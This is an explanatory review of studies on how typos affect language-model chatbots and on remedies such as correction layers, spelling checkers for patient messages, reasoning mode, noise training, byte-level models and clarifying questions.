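Researchers tried correcting a model's input well before today's chatbots. In *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (2019), Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton proposed a word-recognition program to defend text classifiers, which sort text into categories such as positive and negative reviews. The misspellings in their study were attacks, chosen to do as much damage as possible. A classifier also has an easier task than a chatbot, because it can often pick the right category without understanding every detail.

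A blog post from January 2024, *Active typo correction outperforms passive typo correction in GPT-3.5*, describes a small experiment on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. A program put typos into one key word of each question. GPT-3.5 answered 88.8% of the misspelled questions correctly. When it first corrected each question and then answered the corrected version, it got 92.0% right, or about 80 more of the 2,458 questions.

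The test kept only questions that GPT-3.5 had answered correctly without typos, so clean accuracy was 100% by design. Typos lowered accuracy by 11.2 points, and correction regained 3.2 of them. The program garbled each letter with a probability of 10%, 20%, 40% or 80%, and the test left out words that came out unchanged. At the 10% level, more than half of all six-letter words would come out unchanged, so heavily damaged words probably made up most of the test.

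Correction helped most when the typo was mild or the rest of the sentence made the word easy to guess. With harder typos, GPT-3.5 often chose the wrong word and sometimes got a question wrong that it had previously answered correctly. The post suggests that the model largely ignores a string that looks like nonsense but bases its answer on a wrong correction.

The test contained no clean questions, so it could not measure the harm from false corrections. GPT-3.5 sometimes "corrected" words that were already right, though less often when told that the question "may or may not" contain mistakes. The earlier break-even calculation assumed that one message in five contains errors and that each wrong change loses 30 points. Under those assumptions, wrongly changing 2.7% of the clean messages would cancel a gain of 3.2 points on the misspelled ones.

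Wang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Resilience of Large Language Models for Noisy Instructions*, tested correction on clean questions as well as noisy ones. They added typing, grammar, dictation and scanning errors to 1,000 MMLU questions, then had a language model correct each question before it went to the answering model. Of the three models they tried, only GPT-3.5 could repair the different kinds of error. Mistral-7B gained little from correcting its own input. When Llama-2-7B-Chat corrected its own, accuracy fell by up to 5.3% even on clean questions. If that figure means percentage points and four messages in five are clean, the correction layer would have to raise accuracy on the remaining messages by about 21 points to break even.

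The same researchers had GPT-4 check 500 messages that people had sent to a chatbot. It found typing errors, grammatical mistakes or irrelevant content in more than 40% of them. Unless GPT-4 overlooked many typing errors, the share of messages containing them must be lower, so a correction layer would often have nothing to repair.

### Correcting a fixed instruction

The largest gains come from a narrower task. Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions*, damaged the instruction that tells a model what to do, such as "classify the sentiment of this text", and left the text itself clean. They tested Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and Flan-T5 Large, an older and smaller model, on three classification tasks with six instructions each. For every instruction, a program searched for the edits that lowered accuracy most, so these were worst-case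 errors. The researchers measured the relative loss:

performance drop rate = 1 − (accuracy with the damaged instruction / accuracy with the clean one)

The table gives this rate as a percentage, averaged over both models and all three tasks.

| Repair | Misspelled words | Replaced words |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7% | 17.4% |
| The model corrects the instruction once | 1.6% | 13.0% |
| The model corrects it up to five times | 1.5% | 12.5% |
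| A model trained for this correction, up to five times | 3.0% | 7.2% |
| Several versions of the instruction, with a majority vote on the answer | 3.7% | 13.0% |
| Replace influential words with more predictable ones | 11.0% | 18.2% |

A single correction removed about four-fifths of the loss from misspellings but only a quarter of the loss from replaced words, which were correctly spelled. The last method increased both losses. It masks the most influential words in the instruction and fills the gaps with words that make the whole text more predictable. This resembles a corrector that favours common words regardless of what the person typed.

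None of the repairs substantially changed clean instructions, and accuracy with them stayed about the same. But an instruction is easier to correct than a patient's message because it is short and conventional, and contains no names, doses or personal facts. Agrawal and colleagues also kept the category labels, such as "positive" and "negative", free of errors. A developer can correct an instruction once and check it by hand, while a chatbot receives a new message each time.

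A model can also correct the text as part of its answer, without a separate layer. *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (2025) reports tests in which a program inserted noise characters into GSM8K arithmetic problems. Qwen3-30B's accuracy rose from 57.5% to 72.8% when researchers prompted it to remove the noise first. The inserted characters don't resemble ordinary typos, and removing them is simpler than guessing which letter a person meant to type. When the researchers misspelled or shuffled words instead, restating the problem improved accuracy if the damage was mild but not if the text was badly garbled.

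### Trials in which correction regained little

Zhu and colleagues tested several repairs on questions with errors in 10% of the words. In one experiment, they corrected the questions with a spelling checker before giving them to Llama-3.1-8B, used a prompt that took account of noise, or had the model repair the text itself. In another, the much larger Llama-3.3-70B rewrote the questions. The table converts their recovery percentages into accuracy. Each figure is based on 100 questions, so one percentage point equals one question.

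| Version of the question | BoolQ, neighbouring keys | BoolQ, swapped letters | GSM8K, neighbouring keys | GSM8K, swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 83% | 83% | 81% | 81% |
| Misspelled, no repair | 73% | 73% | 65% | 67% |
| Spelling checker | 76% | 72% | 67% | 63% |
| Prompt that took account of noise | 58% | 65% | 61% | 60% |
| Repair by the same model | 13% | 11% | 73% | 67% |
| *Separate experiment:* clean | 79% | 79% | 69% | 69% |
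| Misspelled, no repair | 72% | 71% | 48% | 49% |
| Rewriting by the 70-billion model | 80% | 71% | 48% | 49% |

With the spelling checker, the model answered three and two more questions correctly in the two neighbouring-key tests, and one and four fewer in the two swapped-letter tests, for a net change of zero. Zhu and colleagues report that swapped letters led the checker to choose real but incorrect words. With so few questions, none of the four changes shows that the checker reliably helps or hurts. A prompt that took account of noise lowered accuracy in all four tests, by 4 to 15 points.

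Repair by the same model had the most extreme results. On GSM8K it recovered half the accuracy lost to neighbouring-key errors, but on BoolQ accuracy fell to 13%. The researchers attribute this drop to the model rewriting parts of the BoolQ passages on which the answers depended, but that probably isn't the whole explanation. Guessing yes or no would score about 50%, so 13% suggests that the model often gave no usable answer, perhaps because the rewritten prompt had lost the question or the required format. A correction layer that changed only the user's question would avoid much of this risk.

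The larger model recovered all the lost accuracy in one test and none in the other three. Zhu and colleagues infer that the rewriter's ability isn't the problem, and that correcting the spelling doesn't restore the tokens the model needs. But a correctly restored word in its original place normally produces the original tokens, and accuracy recovered fully when the researchers supplied those tokens directly. The rewriter must therefore have left errors in place or introduced new ones, and the paper doesn't report how many words it restored. A 70-billion-parameter model can presumably correct most single-letter errors in ordinary words.

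In a third set of tests, a program replaced suspicious tokens with the closest familiar ones, but it also changed correct words in the passages. With this correction, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on BoolQ fell from 64% to 53% on text with neighbouring-key errors and from 83% to 65% on text with swapped letters. Its accuracy on HellaSwag fell from 22% to 19%, but that result means little because guessing gives 25%.

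### Finding an error without being able to undo it

Zhu and colleagues then built a defence that looks for the traces typos leave in the tokens. It never sees the clean text, just as a real correction layer would not. It works in three steps:

1. It checks each word for three warning signs: the word is rare or unknown, a small language model finds it surprising in that place, or the tokenizer splits it into unusually many pieces for its length.
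2. If a majority of the signs are present, it flags the word.
3. It replaces the flagged word with the most common known word within two edits.

A more cautious version accepts only words within one edit and makes no change if it finds no good candidate.

The program detected misspellings fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.77 to 0.81. This score combines the share of flagged words that were misspelled with the share of misspelled words that were flagged. Counting the pieces of each word was enough to score 0.70 to 0.75. But the program restored only 67% of the misspelled words, or 70% in the cautious version, and the paper reports a false-repair rate of 22% to 25%.

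The researchers tested the defence on swapped letters with four models and two benchmarks. It significantly raised accuracy in none of the eight combinations and significantly lowered it in one. A 40-word arithmetic problem with errors in 10% of its words has four misspelled words. If the program has a 67% chance of correcting each one, it would fully repair only about 20% of such problems. Zhu and colleagues add that a wrong correction can do more harm than the original typo, because the typo's strange fragments at least show that something is wrong.

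This corrector chose the most common candidate, so one that used the sentence to choose between candidates might do better. The defence did not significantly lower scores on clean questions, but with 100 questions per combination, the test could have missed a loss of several points.

A more basic limit is that no corrector can reliably recover a mistyped number from the message alone, as with mistyped doses. The swaps in these experiments could change digits, so no spelling corrector could have restored all the accuracy lost on GSM8K.

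A model that rewrites the message can only guess at a missing word, and a plausible guess about a symptom may be wrong.

### Rewriting dictated questions

Dictation tools that tidy speech with a language model give indirect evidence about rewriting typed messages. Hu and colleagues had small language models tidy questions phrased like casual speech. A light rewrite shortened the wording but kept the clauses in order, and a heavier one compressed the question into textbook style. The accuracy figures are relative to accuracy on the original written questions. The last column shows how many versions an automatic judge rated as the same question.

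| Version | Relative change, six benchmarks | GSM8K (points) | TruthfulQA (points) | HumanEval (points) | Same question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited casual transcript | −7.4% | −5.7 | −4.1 | −6.2 | 89% |
| Light rewrite by Qwen2.5-7B | −7.0% | −6.6 | −2.5 | −6.3 | 83% |
| Light rewrite by Llama-3.1-8B | −8.1% | −6.4 | −2.2 | −11.0 | 85% |
| Compressed rewrite by Qwen2.5-7B | −24.1% | −26.3 | −2.6 | −14.4 | 73% |

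On average, the light rewrites made almost no difference. They seem to have helped on TruthfulQA, where the model picks from given answers, but not on arithmetic, and one of them made programming results worse. Compression more than tripled the average loss. Hu and colleagues state that a light rewrite recovered 25% to 50% of the loss, although none on GSM8K. But the averages in the table imply that one rewriter recovered about 5% and the other increased the loss.

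Each round of rewriting also risked changing the question. The judge accepted 89% of the casual transcripts, but only 83% to 85% of the light rewrites and 73% of the compressed ones. Among the accepted versions, the losses were 5.5% and 6.4% for the light rewrites, compared with 7.0% for the unedited transcript. Light rewriting may therefore help slightly when it preserves the meaning, though the comparison isn't exact because the judge accepted different questions in each group.

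These results show that text can look cleaner to a person yet be harder for a model to answer correctly. Hu and colleagues advise developers of dictation tools not to restructure what the user said. The results don't show how well spelling correction works on typed messages, because the transcripts contained fillers, false starts and long chains of clauses, while a typed message may need only one changed letter.

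### Correcting what patients write

Trials on health text have measured how well spelling checkers restore the intended words, but they did not involve a chatbot. Zhou and colleagues ran 150 health-forum posts about Zoloft, a brand of the antidepressant sertraline, through Google's spelling checker, which takes the surrounding words into account. The checker made 271 changes to the 21,358 words, and the researchers judged 231 of them (85%) appropriate. In 58 of the changes, the original or corrected word appeared in a standard list of drugs or medical terms. Eight of those 58 were wrong, including one that changed "I'm no chemist" to "I'm no chemistry".

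The checker made 40 wrong changes in 150 posts, or about one for every four posts. The posts averaged 142 words, so a short question to a chatbot would have fewer, but the rate is still high for software that changes text without the user's approval. Many of these mistakes would be harmless, since a reader can guess what "I'm no chemistry" means. The checker was right in 85% of its changes, but that figure doesn't measure how many misspellings it missed.

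The comparison with other programs suggests it missed quite a few. The ratios below are presumably the share of each program's flagged words that it corrected appropriately.

| Program | Appropriate corrections | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Google-based system | 231 of 271 | 85% |
| Microsoft Word 2013 | 313 of 431 | 73% |
| Aspell with a medical dictionary | 353 of 564 | 63% |
| Jazzy | 240 of 574 | 42% |
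| Aspell with a general dictionary | 304 of 763 | 40% |

With medical terms added to its dictionary, Aspell flagged 199 fewer words and appropriately corrected 49 more than it did without them. It also appropriately corrected 122 more words than the Google-based system, which must have missed at least 122 errors if the researchers counted errors the same way for both. But the Google-based system made far fewer wrong changes, 40 compared with Aspell's 211.

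The forum posts also show that a keyword corrector would miss most errors. Of the 271 changes, 151 involved everyday words, 85 involved extra spaces, and only 35 (13%) involved medical terms, including 12 drug names and 8 symptoms. Leaving the other errors alone is reasonable if models understand misspelled everyday words and have trouble mainly with drug names. However, twelve drug names are too few to show how safely the checker handles them. Even if it had corrected all twelve properly, its true failure rate could be as high as 22%.

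### Keyword correction has no safety trial

None of the trials described so far tested whether correcting only key terms makes a chatbot's advice about symptoms or medicines safer. The idea is plausible because errors in medical terms may do more harm than errors in other words, a short list of terms is easier to check than a whole dictionary, and a program that changes fewer words has fewer chances to make false corrections.

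The other trials can't replace the missing one. General spelling correction mostly changes everyday words, so its effect on average accuracy is weak evidence about the effect of correcting drug names. A keyword corrector could prevent or cause a few dangerous answers without changing average accuracy.

A useful trial would put each patient's message through four conditions:

- the clean message
- the clean message after keyword correction
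- the message with ordinary errors
- the message with errors after keyword correction

Comparing the advice with and without correction would show the harm from false corrections when the message is clean and the benefit when it is misspelled. Clinicians would judge the advice without knowing which version of the message the chatbot had received. They would count separately the patients wrongly told to stay at home and the answers about the wrong drug or dose. The messages should include easily confused drug names and correctly spelled names missing from the list.

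Such a trial would have to be larger than most so far. Suppose typos lead a chatbot to give falsely reassuring advice to 15% of patients who need a doctor, and correction lowers that to 10%. Researchers would need about 680 urgent cases in each of two separate groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Testing the same messages with and without correction would probably reduce that number, but 100 would still be too few.

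### Weak models, strong models, search and filters

Weaker models could gain the most from correction because they usually lose more accuracy to typos. The results for Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3.1-8B suggest that they are also poor correctors. Using a separate, stronger corrector avoids that problem, but Llama-3.3-70B helped in only one of four tests. Developers who build products on small models therefore can't assume correction will help and would have to test it on their own users' messages, both clean and misspelled.

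No one seems to have tested a correction layer with today's strongest models. The possible gain depends on how much accuracy these models lose to ordinary typos. GPT-5.2 lost 0.8 points on MMLU, so even a perfect corrector could add no more than that. GPT-5.4 lost 9.3 points to neighbouring-key errors, which leaves much more room for improvement, but Zhu and colleagues did not test a corrector with it. Even GPT-3.5 sometimes has almost nothing to regain. Its average accuracy without examples or written-out reasoning fell by only 0.05% when Zhang, Zhang and colleagues added errors to a collection of exam questions.

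Correction is better applied to the document search, since answers improved when Zhang, Sun and colleagues searched with the clean question. They call over-correction by language models a significant problem and note that the models may not recognise uncommon terms. They therefore gave their own corrector extra training and had it consult retrieved documents, and they report that it made the system more resistant to errors.

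Ordinary spelling checkers can also make search results worse. Perçin and colleagues point out that these checkers often flag "agentic", a recent AI term, and take extra computing time. A search engine could reduce the risk by looking for both the original and the corrected words. A false correction would then add some irrelevant pages but not remove the right ones. The model could still receive the user's original message, so the correction would affect only which documents it reads.

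None of these trials measured whether correction helps safety filters. The early work on classifiers is the closest comparison, since many filters are classifiers, but it dealt with deliberate attacks on older models. A filter could likewise check both versions of a message and raise an alarm if it classifies either as dangerous. This would catch a crisis message whose key word contains a typo, provided the corrector restores the word, and a false correction could not hide a danger that the filter would have detected in the original. It would also produce more false alarms. If the filter wrongly flags 1% of ordinary messages in their original form and 1% in their corrected form, checking both versions would flag between 1% and 2%. Whether that is acceptable depends on what an alarm does, since offering a helpline number does a user much less harm than refusing to answer an urgent question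 about medicine.

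## Other remedies: reasoning, training on errors, character-level models and asking the user

A developer can use a model that handles errors better, or have the chatbot ask the user what they meant, instead of correcting the message before the model reads it.

| Remedy | What it can repair | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Correction layer | Misspelled words it can identify | False corrections the user may never see |
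| Reasoning mode | Words the model can work out from the rest of the message | Slower, more expensive answers |
| Training on errors | Errors like those in the training text | New training, and possibly worse answers to clean messages |
| Reading characters or bytes | Fragmentation, but not the wrong letter itself | A new or converted model |
| Asking the user | Any error the user notices, including a wrong number | An interruption |

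The three remedies that change the model don't help a document search or safety filter that processes the misspelled message separately. A product that uses one of these remedies may still need to correct the message for the search or filter.

### Two opposite results for reasoning mode

Reasoning mode could help with typos because the model can spell the word correctly in its intermediate reasoning and use that spelling in later steps. It could also make the answer worse if the model misreads the word at the start and builds on the mistake.

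Hu and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B with thinking on and off, using the same 164 GSM8K problems and leaving the numerals unaltered. The table shows how many points accuracy fell in each mode from that mode's accuracy on clean text.

| Change to the question | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Random letters | 7.3 | No measurable loss |
| Neighbouring keys | 6.8 | 1.8 |
| Fillers | 2.3 | 1.2 |
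| Casual speech | 6.4 | 5.5 |
| Prepared talk | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Speech compressed into textbook style | 27.0 | 33.5 |

Thinking also raised accuracy on clean text from 78.7% to 88.4%, so with neighbouring-key errors the model solved about 87% of the problems with thinking on and 72% with it off. Thinking helped much less with spoken-style text, perhaps because a misspelled word is visibly wrong, while a rambling sentence can seem to attach a fact to the wrong thing without containing an obvious error.

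Zhu and colleagues found the opposite with GPT-5.4 when they repeated their test of 100 questions per benchmark with reasoning effort set to "high". The table gives the change in points without reasoning, as reported earlier, and with high effort.

| Benchmark | Neighbouring keys | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | −11 / −19 | −1 / −3 |
| PIQA | −16 / −8 | −7 / −1 |
| HellaSwag | −6 / −23 | +3 / −8 |
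| GSM8K | −4 / −9 | −15 / −23 |
| Average | −9.3 / −14.7 | −5.0 / −8.7 |

Zhu and colleagues suggest that a longer chain of reasoning carries an early misreading through more steps. But reasoning reduced the losses on PIQA, and most of the extra loss from neighbouring-key typos came from HellaSwag. Excluding HellaSwag, the average loss was 10.3 points without reasoning and 12.0 with it, a gap that could easily be chance. Over all four benchmarks, the gap was 5.5 points (22 of 400 questions), with a roughly calculated margin of error of about the same size.

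The two experiments overlap only on neighbouring-key errors in GSM8K. Reasoning reduced Qwen3-8B's loss from these errors by about eight questions out of 164 and increased GPT-5.4's by five out of 100. That is too little evidence to conclude that reasoning helps one model and harms the other. Hu and colleagues say they trust the order of their results but not the exact values.

In Zhu and colleagues' test, letter swaps could also change numerals, and typos may have reached the answer options. Hu and colleagues left numerals and answer options intact. A model can't recover a number that is no longer in the message by reasoning longer. Misspelled options might explain the result on HellaSwag, because a model that reasons about how natural each continuation sounds could count a typo against the right answer. Nobody has tested this explanation.

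An older form of reasoning shows why the size of the loss can mislead. Zhu and colleagues also asked GPT-4o either to answer directly or to write out its steps, which they call chain-of-thought prompting. On GSM8K, the results were:

| Prompt | Clean | Neighbouring keys | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 42% | 50% | 40% |
| Write out the steps | 90% | 86% | 70% |

When the model wrote out its steps, swapped letters lowered its accuracy by 20 points, compared with 2 points when it answered directly. Writing out the steps was still better for the user, because the model solved 70% of the misspelled problems that way and 40% when it answered directly. Reasoning did not have the same advantage for GPT-5.4, whose average accuracy with neighbouring-key errors was 75.8% with reasoning and 81.5% without it.

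To settle the disagreement, researchers would need to run both models in both modes on the same misspelled questions, with and without errors in the numerals and answer options. They would need around 1,000 questions per benchmark to detect a five-point difference reliably. They should also count the answers that the output limit cuts off, because a tight limit would make reasoning look harmful if models think longer about misspelled questions. In their main experiments, Hu and colleagues had to switch off Qwen3's thinking because it used up the whole limit and left no answer to score.

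For a developer, reasoning mode is easier to try than a correction layer because it needs no dictionary and leaves the user's text intact. It makes every answer slower and more expensive, but it may also improve answers to clean messages. The model can still misread a drug name when reasoning, and a user who sees only the final answer may not notice.

### Training on text with errors

A developer can also train a model on misspelled text so that it learns to give the same answer with or without the errors. The usual method is to copy clean training examples, insert errors into the copies and keep the original answers as the target. If x is a clean question, x̃ its misspelled copy and y the right answer, training tries to minimise

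loss(x, y) + λ × loss(x̃, y)

where λ sets how much the misspelled copies count. If λ is too low, the model learns little about errors, and if it is too high, answers to clean questions may get worse.

Training models on errors predates today's chatbots. Heigold and colleagues found in 2018 that noise badly degraded common neural models but that training on noisy data could reduce the damage, according to *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025), a study of how models read scrambled words.

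Hu and colleagues tried a light version on Llama-3.1-8B. They trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a model whose own weights stay fixed. The procedure was:

1. The model answers the clean question.
2. The researchers keep only the questions it answers correctly.
3. They train the adapter to produce the same answer when the model receives the altered question.
4. They test it on different random samples, and require that clean accuracy does not fall.

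| Version | Clean | Casual speech | Prepared talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adapter | 60.9% | 57.2% | 60.2% |
| Strong adapter | 58.0% | 58.3% | 58.3% |
| Weak adapter | 60.3% | 56.5% | 58.5% |
| Weak adapter, with internal states pulled towards the clean ones | 60.2% | 56.5% | 58.2% |

The strong adapter closed the gap between clean and casual text, but mostly by making clean results worse. It gained 1.1 points on casual speech and lost 2.9 on clean questions, so a chatbot receiving only these two kinds of message would benefit only if nearly three quarters of them were casual speech. The weak adapter lowered accuracy on clean questions only slightly but didn't help with casual speech.

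Hu and colleagues conclude that light training can't remove the harm from input changes, but they report results only for spoken-style text. Typing errors may be easier to learn, since "hte" nearly always means "the", while rambling sentences have no such fixed correction. The experiment also changed only a small set of weights, so it doesn't rule out success with full training on far more examples.

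*When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026) reports that training with character errors lowered a model's sensitivity score for character noise from 0.30 to 0.17. Training with word-level noise lowered it by the same amount, so the model didn't need to train on character errors to become less sensitive to them. But lower sensitivity doesn't necessarily mean higher accuracy, because a model that gave the same wrong answer to a question with and without errors would also appear stable.

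Zhu and colleagues favour a related method called subword regularization, though they did not test it. During training, the tokenizer randomly varies how it splits each word, so "development" might appear whole in one sentence and in three pieces in another. This keeps the model from depending on a single split. The method should help with fragmentation but not with wrong letters, which did more harm than splitting in *From Tokens to Words*.

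Training on errors is done once, whereas a correction layer must run on every message. The trained model also receives exactly what the user typed, so no correction layer can substitute the wrong drug name. However, the method requires access to the model's weights or to a service that can train it further. The training errors must also resemble those of real users, and MulTypo's artificial errors did not closely resemble Wikipedia's at high error rates. In medicine, a model that has learned to treat small spelling differences as accidents might become less sensitive to the difference between cyclosporine and cycloserine, so a test of this training should include correctly spelled pairs of confusable names.

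### Models that read characters or bytes

A byte-level model reads text as individual bytes instead of words and word pieces, so a typo can't break a word into unfamiliar tokens. There are only 256 possible bytes, and computers store each English letter as one. "Develpoment" therefore differs from "development" in only two of eleven bytes, though the model still has to infer the intended word.

Smaller units split the same text into more pieces, four times as many or more on average according to Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues (2025) in *Bolmo*. A standard model does a full round of computation for each unit, so the extra units require more computation. *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (2025) reports that a plain byte model averaged 44.3% on seven benchmarks, compared with 53.3% for a token model, even though the byte model used more than twice as much computation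 per byte.

Newer designs avoid most of this extra computation by grouping bytes inside the model into patches, often about as long as a word. A small network forms the patches, a large network processes them, and another small network turns the result back into bytes. Patches don't have to come from a fixed list, as a tokenizer's tokens do, so an unfamiliar spelling doesn't have to be split into listed pieces.

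*Byte Latent Transformer* (2024) compared a byte-level model with two token models on altered versions of HellaSwag. All three had about 8 billion parameters. The byte-level model and one token model were trained on the same amount of text with the same amount of computation. The other token model, Llama 3.1, was trained on sixteen times as much text.

| Change to the text | Token model | Llama 3.1, 16 times the text | Byte model |
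|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1% | 80.7% | 80.6% |
| Missing letters | 53.8% | 57.3% | 58.2% |
| Repeated letters | 57.0% | 61.5% | 66.6% |
| Random capitals | 55.3% | 65.0% | 65.7% |
| All capitals | 72.9% | 76.5% | 77.3% |
| Added spaces | 45.6% | 61.3% | 57.9% |
| Average of the five changes | 56.9% | 64.3% | 64.3% |

With equal training, the byte model scored 7.4 points higher on altered text than the model with an ordinary tokenizer. But Llama 3.1, which also uses an ordinary tokenizer, matched the byte model's average, so more training text can make up for much of the difference. The byte model was clearly better than Llama 3.1 only on repeated letters. It also lost 22 points when letters were missing, so the noise was heavy and reading bytes did not prevent the damage.

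*Dynamic Chunking* compared another byte model, H-Net, with a token model that had the same training text and used the same computation per byte. Averaged over the same five kinds of change, H-Net scored 40.9% and the token model 32.3%. About four fifths of that advantage came from the two changes to capital letters. With missing letters, H-Net scored 34.7% and the token model 30.7%, but H-Net was also 4 points better on clean text, so each lost about 27 points. The token model had fewer points to lose because it started closer to the 25% that guessing gives. *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* (2026) changed how a smaller model of the same design groups bytes, which raised the average only from 30.5% to 30.7%.

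The gains may be larger in other writing systems. Korean combines letters into syllable blocks, so one wrong keystroke changes a whole block. *KOMBO* (2026) raised the rate of typos in a Korean inference test from 0% to 40% in steps of five points. Models that read larger units were highly vulnerable, while the performance of those that read characters or their component letters declined gradually. KOMBO's lead over the best earlier model widened as errors increased, so these results support switching to character-level models less strongly at ordinary error rates.

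Developers can also get part of the benefit without giving up tokens. *TokSuite* (2025) compared tokenizers and found that those that keep whole words together tend to be more vulnerable to typing errors than those that use smaller pieces. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) keeps an ordinary tokenizer but builds each token's embedding from its bytes and their positions, so tokens with similar spellings start out with similar embeddings. In a test of 110 pairs of prompts, this made a small model's predictions more stable on every overall measure. Both versions of the model split the misspelled words in the same way, so the gain came from the embeddings. However, the typos were all replaced or swapped letters. A missing letter might disturb this kind of embedding more, because it shifts every later letter to a new position.

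Building a leading model from scratch is expensive, so Minixhofer and colleagues converted an existing one, Olmo 3, to read bytes. They first trained new byte-reading parts to imitate the original tokenizer and embeddings, then trained the whole model together, using less than 1% of a typical training budget. The converted model, Bolmo 7B, scored 75.1% on tests about the characters in words, compared with 56.0% for Olmo 3. These tests measure whether a model knows how words are spelled, not whether it understands misspelled ones. On clean GSM8K problems, Bolmo scored 68.0%, compared with 73.1% for Olmo 3. The researchers attribute most of Bolmo's remaining gap to the extra training in general rather than to the switch to bytes. Still, the 5-point drop is larger than the drop on GSM8K in HIVE from any keyboard error except random letters, so the conversion could lower arithmetic accuracy by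 more than better handling of typos would restore.

According to Minixhofer and colleagues, all leading language models still used tokens made of words and word pieces at the end of 2025. A company that builds its chatbot on a commercial model therefore can't choose a character-level model, but it can add a correction layer in front of any model.

### When to ask the user

All the remedies so far rely on the message itself, which may not contain enough information. "Cyclosprine" could be either of two drugs, and a mistyped 500 mg looks like any other dose. Only the user knows what they meant, so asking them to confirm can recover information that correction layers, reasoning models and byte-level models can't.

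Asking about every suspected error would make a chatbot tiresome to use. Suppose the chatbot's best guess is right with probability u, and that a user who is asked picks the right meaning with probability a. Let H be the harm from answering the wrong question and c the cost of the interruption. Guessing has an expected harm of (1 − u)·H, while asking costs c + (1 − a)·H. Asking is therefore better when

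(a − u) × H > c

With the earlier made-up odds of 4 to 3 for "prednisolne", u is 0.57. If 95% of users would choose correctly when asked, and a wrong answer about the dose is 100 times as bad as an interruption, asking prevents on average 38 times as much harm as it causes. For two similar film titles with the same odds, where a wrong answer is only twice as bad as an interruption, the chatbot should guess. If u is 0.99, as it might be for "amoxicilin", asking would do harm even if users didn't mind the interruption, because they would choose wrongly 5% of the time and the chatbot only 1%.

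The value of a clarifying question depends on how the chatbot words it. A user who isn't sure of a medicine's name may say yes to "Did you mean cyclosporine?" even if that is the wrong drug. A better question gives both names and what the drugs are for, because a person who can't spell a medicine usually knows why they take it. For example, the chatbot could ask, "Do you mean cyclosporine, often taken after a transplant, or cycloserine, an antibiotic for tuberculosis?"

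A chatbot that asks only when it suspects an error will never ask about a wrong dose that looks normal. It could instead repeat the drug, number and unit whenever the answer depends on them, and also state the amount in another form, such as "500 mg, which is half a gram". This takes the user a few seconds to read and also gives them a chance to spot a real-word error. Restating the symptom in the same way might have helped the patient who typed "por".

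In an emergency, asking a clarifying question can do more harm than good. If someone types "chest pian and cant breathe", the chatbot needs to tell them to call an ambulance, because the message has only one sensible reading. When a message has several plausible readings and one of them is an emergency, the chatbot can give the emergency advice first and ask afterwards. If every reading leads to the same advice, it doesn't need to ask.

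These rules rest on guesses about the drawbacks of each choice. None of the correction trials described earlier asked users such questions, and Momryk and Sabodashko did not test their confirmation step. A user study would need to include deliberately wrong suggestions and count how many people accept them. It should also record how many abandon the conversation, since a person who leaves without an answer may be worse off than one who gets an answer with a small mistake.

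### Giving the model both versions

A correction layer can pass on the user's original message with a note, such as "'cyclosprine' may mean cyclosporine or cycloserine", instead of replacing the word. If the suggestion is wrong, the model still has the original and can use the rest of the conversation to work out what the user meant. The note also flags uncertainty that a silent correction would hide, which gives the model a reason to ask the user.

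Some evidence on how models read misspelled words suggests this could work. Clean tokens restored accuracy in Zhu and colleagues' experiments, and a correct note would supply them, though the damaged tokens would remain in the message. The note would also make the message longer, but neutral extra words did little harm in their tests. A reasoning model does something similar when it writes the corrected word while the original stays in the message. This may be why thinking helped Qwen3-8B with typos.

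The note could also mislead the model, which may follow a confidently worded suggestion over the user's own spelling. A false correction would then do almost as much damage as a silent replacement. Listing several candidates, or stating how likely each one is, might reduce this risk.

The correction trials described earlier did not compare such a note with passing on the corrected text alone, so its advantage is still a prediction. Researchers could easily test it by adding the note as another condition in the keyword-correction trial outlined above. The most informative messages would be those in which the suggested drug is wrong and the rest of the message shows which one the user meant.
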